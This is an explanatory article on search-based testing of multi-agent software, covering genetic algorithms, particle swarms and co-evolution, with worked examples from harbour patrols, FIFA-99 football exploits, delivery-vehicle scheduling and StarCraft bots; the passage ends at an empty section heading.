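# Search-based testing of agent systems with genetic algorithms and particle swarms

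## What is search-based testing of agent systems?

Search-based testing of agent systems uses an optimisation algorithm to look for failures in autonomous software by designing the other agents that the software meets. The algorithm produces a plan of attack, a simulator runs it against the agents under test, and a score records how close those agents came to misbehaving. The algorithm then uses the score to produce a better plan. Researchers have tried this on computer opponents in video games, simulated rescue teams, harbour patrols, wireless networks and, more recently, agents that run on large language models.

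### Agents, groups and emergent behaviour

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in a situation and picks an action. *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (Kidney and Denzinger, 2006) defines an agent by four things: the situations it can be in, the actions open to it, the possible contents of its memory, and a function that maps a situation and a memory state to the next action. This definition of an agent is deliberately broad, and both a thermostat and a person holding a game controller fit it. A multi-agent system (MAS) is a set of agents plus the environment they share, though each agent may see only part of that environment.

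Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole group that is hard to foresee from the behaviour of its members. Designers often want it: ants forage well as a colony although each ant follows simple local rules. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, look at the unwanted kind and put it in a formula. Let F be a specification, meaning a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is acceptable. Let π₁ to π_N be the policies of the N agents, and π their joint behaviour. The system has an emergent property when

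F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict one gets by checking each agent and joining the answers with "and".

Altmann and colleagues give the example of two agents that start on either side of a narrow door, at equal distances from it, each with a target on the far side. Each takes the shortest path, which would be the right choice for an agent on its own. They reach the door at the same moment and block each other, so neither reaches its target. This happened both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that had learned by trial and error. A tester who checked either agent alone would find nothing wrong with it. Altmann and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the designer has one goal for the whole system but must write a separate goal for each agent, and part of the overall goal is lost when it is divided.

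### Three roles and a cycle

To find failures of this kind, a tester has to run the agents alongside other agents. Kidney and Denzinger divide the agents into three roles. The tested agents are those whose behaviour is in question. The search controls the attack agents, which interact with the tested agents to provoke a failure. Bystander agents also act in the environment, but they are not being tested and the search does not control them. In *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, Denzinger describes bystanders as systems that the testers cannot, or do not want to, replace with attack agents.

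The word "attack" is a little misleading, because attack agents may stand for ordinary users or teammates. Kidney and Denzinger chose the word because "tester" and "tested" look too much alike. In their experiment with a simulated rescue team, one set of attack agents evolved to be as helpful as possible.

In each round of the test, a learning program writes a strategy for every attack agent, and each agent carries out its strategy. The program then observes what happened, resets the tested agents, and starts the next round.

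Suppose a patrol boat guards a pier, and its software follows one rule: pick the nearest unidentified boat on the radar and chase it until it is stopped. The patrol boat is the tested agent. Two intruders, A and B, are the attack agents. A ferry that crosses the harbour on its timetable is a bystander. The failure condition is a yes-or-no test of whether the record of the run shows an intruder touching the pier.

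A random generator produces the first candidate attack, which is a complete plan for both intruders. A wanders about in the east and B heads straight in from the south. The patrol boat stops B 900 metres from the pier, so the plan scores 900, where a lower score means a better attack. The tester returns the patrol boat to its mooring, clears its memory and runs another plan, in which B sets off six minutes after A. The patrol boat deals with A first and stops B only 300 metres from the pier. The search keeps that plan and varies it. Dozens of runs later, it finds a version in which A comes in from the east, then turns and heads for the open sea. A remains the nearest boat throughout, so the patrol boat follows it out, and B reaches the pier. The search has found a decoy attack without anyone having to think of it, and the tester can replay and study the recorded plan to understand a failure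 that a test with a single slow intruder would have missed.

Without the reset, the second score would depend on where the first run had left the patrol boat. Even with a reset, the same plan may score differently from run to run, since the ferry may run late or the patrol software may contain a random element. Kidney and Denzinger deal with this by running the same plan several times and adding up the scores. Distance to the pier is a very crude score, and designing a better one is a large part of the work.

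The attack agents in this example are simple: each follows a fixed list of actions, and they cooperate only because a single learner produced both lists. Kidney and Denzinger count this simplicity as a strength. An attack agent can be much simpler than the agents it tests because it only has to bring about one behaviour in one setting, while they have to cope with everything. But a fixed list cannot react to surprises. For teams of patrolling robots, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) instead simulated an intruder that observes the patrol and uses a machine-learning model to try to get in undetected within a limited time. It outperformed earlier model intruders, so it is a harder test for a patrol.

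### Why testers do not simply check everything

Suppose a run lasts half an hour, and each intruder boat chooses once a minute between staying put and moving in one of eight directions. Two boats then have 81 possible joint moves each minute and about 10⁵⁷ possible plans for the whole run. Even in this toy harbour, a simulator that ran a billion plans a second would need more than 10⁴⁰ years to try them all.

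Engineers have nonetheless long treated exhaustive testing as the norm. The US Department of Defense (2018), writing on autonomous systems, named "testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs" as the standard practice. *Application of genetic algorithm for flight system verification and validation* reports that as spacecraft and aircraft software grew, trying every behaviour took too long, and many testers switched to random samples. Kidney and Denzinger found much the same in software testing generally, where testers fed in random sequences of interactions, looked at the results and then built further sequences by hand. Hand-built tests are weak at finding failures that occur only when several conditions combine in a particular way, as with the decoy in the harbour. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, write that scripted scenarios and physical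 trials of driverless ground vehicles may miss rare but critical failures that depend on precise combinations of inputs.

Tree search, the classical method of chess programs, is more systematic. The program starts from the present state, draws a branch for each possible action, repeats this from each resulting state, and cuts off the branches that look unpromising. Chan, Denzinger and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, explain why this breaks down in a large game. Because of chance, one action from one state can lead to many possible states. For example, a pass in a football game may land a little to the left of where the player aimed it. Cutting branches also requires a good prediction of what each action will lead to, which Chan and colleagues thought nearly impossible for such games. Without the cuts, tree search becomes plain enumeration,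 and a full match or quest can take tens of thousands of actions.

They concluded that only an evolutionary approach seemed feasible, which was a fair judgement in 2004 but is too strong now. Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers of the board game Go developed from 2006 onwards, samples possible continuations at random instead of listing them as older methods do, and it copes with both chance and very wide trees. The argument against exhaustive checking still holds. Denzinger adds a theoretical limit to the practical one, which is that no general method can predict whether even a well-defined event will ever happen in a system, although prediction is possible in special cases.

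### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

*The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* (Davies, McMaster and Stark, 1994) describes a genetic algorithm as "a search algorithm based on the mechanics of natural selection". The algorithm starts with a population of randomly generated candidate solutions, here a few dozen attack plans. It runs each plan and ranks them by a score called fitness. Plans with better fitness are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines two parents into a new plan, for instance by joining the first ten minutes of one to the last twenty of the other. Mutation changes a detail, such as one intruder's heading in minute twelve. The new plans replace old ones, often the worst, and the process repeats until a plan breaks the tested system or the testing time runs out. The algorithm has no built-in knowledge of harbours or boats. How well it works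 depends on whether parts of a fairly good plan tend to be useful in a better one.

Particle swarm optimisation is modelled on flocks of birds. Each candidate is a particle, a point in a space whose coordinates are numbers. In the harbour example, these might be the starting position, speed and waiting time of each intruder. Every particle also has a velocity. After each round of runs, the algorithm adjusts the velocity so that the particle moves partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any particle in its group has visited, with some randomness added. The swarm spreads out at first and later gathers around promising regions. The algorithm keeps the same particles throughout instead of discarding some and breeding new ones. Because the coordinates are numbers, the method suits attacks described by directions, speeds and times, and Denzinger's colleagues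 at the University of Calgary began using it to test harbour patrols in 2009.

### Red-teaming and exploratory testing

Both methods can automate red-teaming, which people also do by hand. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. *Automated Red Teaming for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project page of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes the computer-security version as an offensive exercise that imitates an adversary, with targets that include power grids and fleets of electric vehicles. *Automated Testing of Physical Security* (Thornton, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to surveillance systems with many mobile sensors. The paper uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for unexpected behaviours of the whole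 system that an intruder could exploit. Search-based testing counts as automated red-teaming whenever its attack agents represent opponents. When they represent clumsy users or helpful teammates, the procedure is the same but the name fits less well.

Exploratory testing is an older term from software engineering for choosing each test based on what the last one revealed, rather than scripting all the tests in advance. A search algorithm does this automatically, thousands of times. The Calgary group's *Bibliography for our works on using learning of behavior* lists two papers by Hudson and Denzinger, from 2019 and 2020, with "exploratory" in their titles.

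### Origins

The idea grew out of work on learning at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, used genetic algorithms to learn tactical rules from a simple flight simulator. Schultz, Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong then used a genetic algorithm to test an existing controller. They presented "Adaptive Testing of Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles" at a 1992 symposium on underwater vehicles and followed it with a journal article, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, 1993). Their genetic algorithm chose combinations of faults, a simulator imposed them on the vehicle, and the search favoured combinations that made the controller do something noteworthy. They searched for the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance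 and the largest set that it could tolerate without much loss.

Faults, unlike attackers, do not act on a plan. Davies and colleagues, at a US Navy aircraft test centre, came closer to an attack agent in 1994 when they evolved the flight path of a hostile interceptor against a fighter escort. When they used plain distance as the score, the algorithm produced flights at negative altitude. With a more careful score, it spent its time learning to approach the target and did not find the 60-degree "lethal cone" around it in the time allowed. The trouble was due partly to the Macintosh II on which the algorithm ran and partly to the set-up, and Davies and colleagues recommended excluding impossible flights before the search considers them. They exposed no flaw in a real aircraft system.

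The Calgary work began to appear in 2004. Denzinger had spent years on methods by which groups of agents learn to cooperate, and he and his colleagues now used such methods to test other people's software. In one paper that year, Denzinger and Williams tested operating systems. In the other, Chan and colleagues worked with the games company Electronic Arts on its football game FIFA-99. The search replaced the human player and evolved sequences of button presses, while the game's own footballers were the tested agents. The "failure" was a goal scored from the kickoff without the ball going out of play or the other side gaining possession.

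Some early sequences scored in all ten evaluation runs but failed when the researchers watched them again, because the game's random number generator was not very random when a program called it often in a short time. Chan and colleagues therefore replayed each sequence 100 times, with pauses, and kept it only if it scored at least 80 times. About a hundred sequences survived. In one of them, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line near the corner, and the defender slows down as if the ball were sure to go out. The winger catches up with the ball and crosses to a free teammate, who scores. This would be realistic if it happened once, but the defender repeatedly makes the same mistake.

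Chan and colleagues did not consider these goals serious faults, and they chose the example partly to avoid publishing worse ones. They also noted that a human player would struggle to repeat the sequences because the button presses must be timed so exactly.

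## How is a timed attack written so that a search can change it?

The basic form is a list of actions for each attack agent. A candidate attack by n agents with l actions each looks like this:

((a₁,₁, …, a₁,ₗ), …, (aₙ,₁, …, aₙ,ₗ)),

where a₂,₅ is the fifth action of the second agent. In the rescue simulator that Kidney and Denzinger used, two attack agents acted once in each of 50 rounds, so a candidate had 100 entries. Blackadar and Denzinger (2011), in *Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries*, tested computer players of a battle game and gave each of their own units one action per second for up to five minutes. A side with 28 units then needs 8,400 entries.

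Lists suit a search because changing one entry, or replacing part of one list with part of another, still produces a list. Each candidate holds the lists of all the attack agents, so the search scores the agents as a team, although those in the rescue simulator sent each other no messages.

### Keeping every list executable

Which actions are legal depends on the situation. In a football game, a throw-in is possible only when the ball has gone out. If the search changes the tenth action in a list, the ball may be somewhere else by the fortieth, and a throw-in written there would no longer be legal. The tester could discard or repair such lists, but both waste effort.

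Chan and colleagues stored numbers instead of actions, so that any list of numbers the search produces can be run. At each step, the program numbers the currently legal actions from 0 in a fixed order, divides the stored number by the count of legal actions, and selects the action whose number matches the remainder. If the stored number is 14 and five actions are legal, the remainder is 4, so the agent takes the last of the five. If six actions are legal, the remainder is 2, so it takes the third.

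Other fields also use remainders this way. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018) describes a fuzzer that turns a string of numbers into a valid structured document by taking remainders. Grammatical evolution, a kind of genetic algorithm that writes programs, uses remainders to pick its grammar rules. *Evolution of Scikit-Learn Pipelines with Dynamic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2020) names two common criticisms of grammatical evolution, and both apply to attack plans. They are high redundancy, where many different strings of numbers produce the same result, and low locality, where a small change to the numbers can change the result a lot.

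Redundancy means that different numbers give the same result. With five legal actions, changing 14 to 9 does nothing, so the tester may evaluate the same attack twice. Some actions can also be selected slightly more often than others. If stored numbers run from 0 to 15, four of them (0, 5, 10 and 15) select the first action and only three select each of the others. A random list then picks the first action a quarter of the time instead of a fifth.

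Low locality, where changing one number can also change the agent's next move, is more troublesome. Suppose a list begins 14, 7, and the first action leads to a situation with four legal actions. The 7 then selects action 3. If the search changes the 14 to 13, the new first action may lead to a situation with six legal actions, where the same 7 selects action 1.

Fuzzing researchers call this the havoc effect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)* with twelve numbers that encode a small branching tree. The first number decides whether the root has a left branch. If it changes, the program uses the later numbers for different purposes and never reads the last six. One remedy is to store each number together with the place where the program uses it, so that removing the left branch does not change the right one. *The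 Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such remedies on seven Java applications. The remedies made changes more controlled and could reach significantly more of the tested code, but they added a lot of computing time. Destructive changes also remained useful for finding new behaviour.

Such remedies have limited effect on attack plans run in a simulation. Changing an early action will make the tested agents respond differently, so the rest of the run may change even if every later action in the plan stays the same.

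### Three ways to write down time

An attack often depends on when an agent acts as much as on what it does. The simplest way to encode this is to divide the run into fixed steps and list one action for each step, with "do nothing" as one of the options. Chan and colleagues did this in their football test, where a longer wait was a longer row of "do nothing" entries. The method needs no special treatment of time, but the lists grow quickly and an action can only be timed to the nearest step. StarCraft runs at 24 frames per second, and Blackadar and Denzinger's units acted on every 24th frame. A five-minute list would have grown from 300 entries per unit to 7,200 if the units had acted on every frame.

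For systems in which agents do not act in step, Kidney and Denzinger proposed storing a delay before each action. Each entry is then a pair, such as "wait five minutes, then turn north". Their experiment ran in rounds and did not need delays, so it gives no evidence of how well delays work.

The remaining option is to store the time of each event. *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences* (Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues, 2009) pairs each delivery order with the time at which the delivery vehicles learn of it. The search doesn't need to keep these pairs in sequence, because the program sorts them by time before each run.

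Suppose an agent acts at times 3, 8 and 10. One change has a different effect in each encoding:

| Encoding | What the list contains | One change | Times after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Ten entries, seven of them "do nothing" | Put an action at step 6 | 3, 6, 8, 10 |
| Delays | 3, 5, 2 | Change the first delay to 6 | 6, 11, 13 |
| Absolute times | 3, 8, 10 | Move the first event to 9 | 8, 9, 10, with the first event now second |

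With delays, changing one delay shifts every later action and keeps the gaps between them. This would suit the harbour attack in which B sets off six minutes after A, because changing B's first delay moves its whole approach, including the turns. With absolute times, the search would have to move each turn separately. But changing a delay can't make the second action happen before the first, whereas changing one absolute time can. Fixed steps make moving any action awkward. To move the first action from step 3 to step 6, the search must delete it from step 3 and add it at step 6, and a plan with only one of those changes may score worse than the original.

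Some tests leave the timing of actions out of the plan. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a genetic algorithm changes conditions such as the agents' starting positions, and the trained agents then act on their own. The plan is a much shorter list, but a list of starting positions cannot specify that an order arrives just after the nearest vehicle has left.

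### The delivery test

Hudson and colleagues, at the universities of Calgary and Augsburg, looked for badly timed orders in tests of two delivery vehicles on a 10 × 10 grid with a depot in the middle. The vehicles had no dispatcher. When an order came in, its pickup and delivery points gave off a simulated scent that spread across the grid and faded. Each vehicle sensed only the scents that had reached its square, scored every order and drove towards the best one. It also left a short trail to discourage the other vehicle from pursuing the same order.

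The only attack agent was a source of orders. Each order had a pickup point, a delivery point and a time of announcement, and the search could change any of them. The vehicles could carry one load at a time. Fitness compared the distance they drove with the distance in a near-optimal solution:

fitness = (distance driven ÷ near-optimal distance) − 1.

A higher value meant a better attack, and zero meant the vehicles had done as well as the near-optimal solution. A separate genetic algorithm computed that solution for every candidate, because the available exact method would have taken years for the whole experiment.

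Hudson and colleagues ran the search five times for each number of orders. With two orders, the worst lists made the vehicles drive 2.6 times the near-optimal distance on average. With four to ten orders, the average was between 3.4 and 3.6 times that distance, and the worst single result was 4.9 times. The five searches with ten orders took 8.6 hours in total.

The worst list had four orders:

- time 1: from B to F
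- time 17: from A to B
- time 57: from C to A
- time 93: from E to D.

The vehicles drove 76.2 units of distance. They repeatedly turned for home, then set out again for a new order, and sometimes abandoned it because the other vehicle had claimed it. One vehicle could have done all four orders in 15.3 units by starting with the last to arrive and working backwards, because the trips from C to A, A to B and B to F would then join end to end.

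This attack is clever, but comparing the vehicles' route with the near-optimal one is somewhat unfair. To match that route, the vehicles would have had to leave the first order waiting until the last one arrived at time 93, and the system had no advance information about that last order. The factor of 3.5 therefore reflects both weaknesses in the system and the extra driving that is unavoidable when future orders are unknown. Running another dispatching method on the same orders would help to separate the two. Hudson and colleagues also counted only distance, a measure the system was not designed for, and acknowledged that this made bad results more likely. A firm that values robustness might still accept such a factor, but the extra driving could ruin another firm.

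They then tested a version with a learning advisor. The advisor sat at the depot, collected the vehicles' records after each round of orders and looked for recurring orders. If the vehicles handled these badly, it worked out a better solution and told particular vehicles to leave particular pickups to others. This advice could do harm when the orders changed.

A candidate attack on this version consisted of two lists. The vehicles worked through a "setup" list repeatedly until the advisor had adapted them to it, and then received a "break" list once. Hudson and colleagues first tried to score only the damage that the advice did on the break list. But many early candidates led to no advice at all, so they added two further terms:

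fitness = 1 + (25P + T + 5A) ÷ near-optimal distance for the break list.

P is the distance the advice adds on the break list, T is how much the advised vehicles' distance exceeds the near-optimal distance on that list, and A is the distance the advice saves on the setup list. Any negative term counts as zero, and higher fitness again means a better attack.

One successful pair of lists had only two orders in each. The setup list sent loads from C to A at time 0 and from D to F at time 18. The advisor calculated that one vehicle could do both jobs and instructed the other to ignore pickups at C and D. The break list then sent loads from B to C at time 9 and from D to E at time 18. Without advice, the advised vehicle would have done both jobs. With advice, it delivered to C but ignored the order at D, so the other vehicle had to make a separate trip. The advisor's rule specified the pickup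 point, load size and time, but not the destination, so it also applied to the order from D to E, which it was not meant to cover.

On average, the advice made the vehicles drive 1.7 to 2.0 times as far on the break list as they would have without it, and 2.1 times as far in the worst case. Hudson and colleagues thought this a good result because such a complete change of orders should be rare. Their conference paper the following year, *Efficiency Testing of Self-adapting Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, concluded that adaptation had less potential for inefficiency than the basic system already had.

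That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two factors have different baselines. The basic system's factor of 3.5 is relative to a near-optimal solution, while the advised system's factor of 2 is relative to the basic system. If the basic system drives 1.8 times the near-optimal distance on some break list and the advice doubles that, the advised vehicles drive 3.6 times the near-optimal distance. The experiment shows that bad advice can double the distance driven, but not that the advised system stays within twice the shortest possible distance. Neither factor is an upper limit, because the search may miss the worst list, as Hudson and colleagues point out.

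### Why a simple attacker can be enough

The source of orders in this test was barely an agent, since it could not see the vehicles and had no memory or goals, yet it exposed weaknesses in a much more complex system. This fits Kidney and Denzinger's argument that an attacker can be simple because it only has to provoke one behaviour in one setting.

The argument is sound, but it leaves out the time needed to find a simple attacker. A fixed list can exploit a vehicle's habits because the search has already tried many lists and measured how the vehicle responds. This takes a long time even for a small search. In the rescue simulator, a search with a population of only seven candidates over ten generations took about five hours.

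In the StarCraft tests, plain lists were better at crashing opponents than at winning battles. Three of the competition entries crashed, and Blackadar and Denzinger could reproduce the crashes at will even with the simplest attackers. One entry crashed within the first five games, before the search had improved anything. Across ten pairings of an opponent with a battle scenario, lists of basic moves and attacks won none. Adding macro actions for single units, such as moving into range of the weakest enemy and attacking it, produced one win. Once macro actions could also coordinate several units, the search found a win in all ten. Each search had only 200 candidates to try, so plain lists might have done better with more time. Still, the result fits Kidney and Denzinger's expectation that more complex systems may call for somewhat more sophisticated attackers.

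### What a fixed list cannot do

Engineers call a plan open-loop if its actions are fixed in advance, and closed-loop if they depend on the results of earlier actions. An open-loop plan can work as well as a closed-loop one if the simulator and the tested agents behave identically in every run. A given plan then always leads to the same situation at minute twelve, so the search can choose the right action for it in advance.

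A memorized sequence of actions can score well in old Atari games, which researchers use to evaluate learning programs. The standard simulator for these games originally had no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program that remembers the best sequence of actions it has found and repeats it with occasional random changes. In the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 4,173 for the better of two conventional learning programs. It did much worse than they did in some other games, including Freeway, where it scored about 1 and they scored about 32. Adding small random disturbances to the simulator made the Brute fail.

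The disturbance was "sticky actions", meaning that at each step after the first, the game may ignore the new action and repeat the previous one. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the recommended chance of this as 25%. At that rate, a list of ten actions, each different from the one before, has a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) of running exactly as written. Few attacks need to run exactly as written, but one that depends on a decoy turning at the right moment may fail if the decoy turns late. Repeated replays, as in the football test, can filter out fragile attacks, but they cannot find an attack that works only if the attacker watches the tested agents and responds.

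Testers can keep the list and still make the attack react somewhat to the situation. Taking remainders does this crudely, because the same number selects different actions in different situations. The StarCraft lists also included more reactive actions, such as "attack the closest enemy in range", where each unit's target depended on where the enemies were at that moment. Units without orders also reacted by default, since the game makes them fight back or run away when something attacks them.

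A more thorough solution is to use the search to generate rules of the form "if this has happened, do that". *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) tried this with teams of simulated attackers and defenders on a computer network. Conditions gave the attackers useful information, but they also enlarged the search space, because one conditional rule can contain another. Giving a whole team the same controller shrinks the space but makes its members less able to adapt to their own circumstances.

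## How are actions with parameters and coordinated moves encoded?

Some actions need numeric parameters. A pitch in a baseball game needs a target, and a boat changing course needs a heading and a speed. The simplest way to encode such an action is to store its parameter values beside it in the list, initialise them randomly, and add a mutation that changes them.

Denzinger, Loose and colleagues considered this but decided against it in *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games* (2005). They wanted to test corner kicks in FIFA-99, the football game in which Chan and colleagues had evolved ways to score from the kickoff. A corner kick takes three values: two coordinates and an angle to the plane of the field. After the kick, the player has twelve basic actions, such as passing, shooting, moving left and switching control to another footballer.

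If each of the three values has 100 possible settings, there are a million different corner kicks. The next two basic actions have 144 possible combinations, so a search over the kick and these actions together covers 144 million plans. If the best kick did not depend on what followed it, a tester could search for the kick and the follow-up separately and would have only 1,000,144 options to consider. In practice they depend on each other only partly, because a ball that drops at the feet of an unmarked attacker is a good start for many follow-ups.

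A single list makes no use of this partial independence, because the whole plan gets one score. For example, the follow-up "move left, shoot" leads to a goal after a well-placed corner, but most corners early in the search are poor. If the corner in this plan goes straight to the goalkeeper, the plan scores badly and the search drops the follow-up along with the kick. The search can also drop a well-placed corner because a senseless run came after it.

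Targeted operators, which change a plan just before the point where a run moved away from the failure, would make this worse. Early on, that point is usually the kick, so the operators would make most of their changes there. Denzinger and colleagues also expected that it would be hard to decide how often to mutate values and how often to mutate actions.

### Two populations

One population held the parameter values and another held the action sequences. This relies on the parameterised action coming first. Winning a corner is a separate testing goal, so a tester can save the game at that point and start every run from the save. One generation then goes as follows.

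1. The search has 20 value combinations and ten action sequences. It pairs every sequence with every value combination, which gives 200 pairs.
2. For each pair, the program loads the saved game, takes the corner with those values and carries out the sequence.
3. The program scores the run, and a low score is good. If the run meets the failure condition, its score is the number of actions that took. Otherwise the program adds up the nearness measure after each action, which usually gives a far larger number.
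4. Each sequence and each value combination gets a fitness from the runs it took part in.
5. Each population produces its next generation separately, and both move on at the same pace.

The fitness of a sequence a is the sum of its scores with all 20 value combinations:

fitness(a) = score(v₁, a) + … + score(v₂₀, a).

The fitness of a value combination v has an extra term for the position straight after the kick, before any other action can spoil it:

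fitness(v) = 20 × [near(v, a₁) + … + near(v, a₁₀)] + [score(v, a₁) + … + score(v, a₁₀)].

Here near(v, a₁) is the nearness measure just after the kick in the run with sequence a₁. It can differ between runs with the same values because the game involves chance. Lower fitness is better in both populations. Losing the ball adds a heavy penalty to the nearness measure, so a corner that goes to the opponents gets a very bad fitness whatever the sequences do afterwards. This lets the search evaluate the kick separately, which is not possible with a single list.

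Adding up the scores favours sequences that work with many different kicks. Suppose that none of these six runs ended in a goal:

| | Values A | Values B | Values C | Sum | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 1,020 | 20 |
| Sequence 2 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 300 |

Sequence 2 has the better sum, although it never comes close to scoring. Sequence 1 has the best single result because it nearly scores with values A. A search that uses the sum may therefore discard a sequence that needed only a slight change to one kick. This risk ends once a pair has scored, because the program sets that pair aside for further testing.

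Researchers call this kind of search cooperative co-evolution. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, trace it to work by Potter and De Jong in 1994 and say that an individual is usually scored by its best, worst or average result. They note that pairing every individual with every member of the other population would be ideal but usually takes too much computation. Doubling both football populations, for instance, would raise the number of runs per generation from 200 to 800. Common shortcuts are to pair each individual with the best member of the other population, a few random members, or a small archive of informative ones.

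### The corner-kick test

The failure condition was a goal or a penalty. As in the kickoff test, Denzinger and colleagues required a pair that met the condition once to succeed in at least 80 of 100 replays. Every search produced at least one pair that passed this check and scored a goal.

The shortest scoring sequence took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to find. The kick had coordinates −1954 and −620 and an angle of 28.1 degrees, and only two actions followed it, left and shoot. The attacker controls the ball and moves away from the goal, the goalkeeper comes out, and the attacker shoots past him. This scored every time. Two seconds earlier, the same search had found another goal from the same kick, with the actions down-right, up and shoot. A different search took 7 minutes and 22 seconds to find a goal with four actions after a different kick.

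The separate population of values was meant to produce a kick like this one, which works with two follow-ups. But Denzinger and colleagues did not run a search with values and actions in a single list, so we can't tell from these times whether two populations are faster. The problem was also fairly easy once the kick was right, because about one random sequence in 144 begins with "left, shoot" if all twelve actions are legal.

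The search found more ways to win a penalty than to score a goal, and some were odd. In one, the sequence switches control from the attacker with the ball to a teammate. The game's software takes over the first attacker and dribbles nearly out of the penalty area. Control switches back just as a defender brings the attacker down from behind, slightly inside the area. The defenders consistently committed this pointless foul. Several other sequences won penalties by handing the key attacker over to the computer. Denzinger and colleagues point out that designers do not expect people to play like this, so they do not test it much.

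### Evidence for and against splitting the search

Later work on driving software includes the comparison that the football test lacked. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses one population of traffic scenarios and another of changes to a scenario, such as a pedestrian appearing in front of the car. Each change has an expected effect, such as the car slowing down by at least 20%. Fitness measures how far the car departs from that expectation, so higher values are better here, and each scenario or change keeps the score from its best pairing. With 200 simulations per search, each taking about two minutes, the method consistently outperformed both random search and a genetic algorithm with one population.

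Sharifi and colleagues paired scenarios with the behaviour of a car's object-detection component and looked for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. Their search used two populations and was significantly more effective than a standard genetic algorithm or random search.

These results suggest that the 2005 design is sensible, but they do not show how much the split itself contributes, because Yousefizadeh and colleagues, for example, also kept archives and removed near-duplicates from each population. Neither study dealt with an action and its own parameters.

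The football design is also limited in practice to one parameterised action, at the start of the run. A harbour attack in which every entry is a turn with a heading and a speed would need a different method, such as a particle swarm.

Another option is to keep values and actions in one plan but give each its own form of crossover. Olsthoorn, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2021) did this in *Hybrid Multi-level Crossover for Unit Test Case Generation* for tests of Java code, where a test is a sequence of calls with input values. Ordinary crossover copies the input values unchanged. Their version also finds calls to the same function in both parent tests and mixes their values. It creates new numbers near the two old ones, and it cuts and joins pieces of text.

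In the harbour example, the new crossover might combine a turn to 40 degrees in one plan with a turn to 60 degrees in another to produce a turn to 52, but it would never mix a heading with a speed. It significantly increased the amount of code the tests reached in about 30% of the classes, by up to 19%. Unlike the two-layer method, it lets parameterised actions appear anywhere in a plan. But the plan still gets only one score, so a good action with poor values still looks bad.

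### Macro actions for one unit and for groups

Parameters add detail to an action, while a macro action lets one entry in the list stand for a series of basic actions. *Improving Testing of Multi-Unit Computer Players for Unwanted Behavior using Coordination Macros* (Atalla and Denzinger, 2009) used macros to test computer players of ORTS, a strategy game in which each side commands many units at once. With macros, the search found weaknesses much faster than the earlier method, or found ones that method had missed within the same resource limit.

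Blackadar and Denzinger extended the idea for their StarCraft test. Each of their units had six basic actions: move a set distance north, east, south or west, attack the closest enemy in range, or attack the weakest enemy in range. They added macros for single units. One made a unit walk towards the closest enemy until it was in range and then attack. Another did the same with the weakest enemy, with a version for each type of enemy unit if there were several. Medics could also walk to the weakest friendly unit and heal it, treating others on the way.

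They used four macros for groups:

- "Gather" moves all units towards the centre of the group.
- "Team attack" sends a group of units against the weakest enemy.
- "Stim" makes every marine (a foot soldier with a gun) that has enemies nearby speed up at the cost of some health.
- "Team heal" moves injured units away from the enemy and towards a medic, who comes to meet them.

To carry out a macro, a unit must store the macro in progress, the number of steps left, and the other units taking part. A group macro starts as soon as one unit reaches it in its list, and it overrides what the others had planned. Suppose marine 1's list starts with "north, team attack" and marine 2's with "east, east". In the first second, marine 1 goes north and marine 2 goes east. In the next, marine 1 starts the team attack, so marine 2 ignores its second "east" and both head for the weakest enemy. If that enemy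 dies, the group has to agree on a new target.

Macros also change the effects of mutation. Mutating an entry that a macro overrides has no effect, so the search can waste a whole game testing a plan it has already tried. A mutation to the entry that starts the macro can redirect the entire group.

### How large the space of plans is

In the largest StarCraft scenario, a plan for 28 units has 8,400 entries, 300 for each unit. Six basic actions per entry give

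6⁸⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁵³⁶

possible plans. The search could try only about 200 of them, in ten generations of 20, and at five minutes a game even those would take almost 17 hours.

The figure is too high as a measure of difficulty, because many plans lead to the same battle. If a unit dies after 40 seconds, its other 260 entries have no effect. The share of plans that would win matters more, and it appears to be tiny among lists of basic actions.

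A rough calculation suggests why. In a random list of 300 basic actions, about 200 are moves. These go in random directions and mostly cancel out, so on open ground the unit typically ends up only about 14 moves from where it started. The chance that all 28 units pick the same given action in the same second is about one in 6 × 10²¹. With macros, a single entry gets a unit to the enemy, and another makes a group attack together.

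Macros enlarge the search space because Blackadar and Denzinger added them to the basic actions rather than replacing any. Even with just the two single-unit attacks plus "gather" and "team attack", each entry has ten options instead of six, and the number of possible lists rises to 10⁸⁴⁰⁰. Macros still help because a much larger share of those lists contains sensible fighting.

### The StarCraft test

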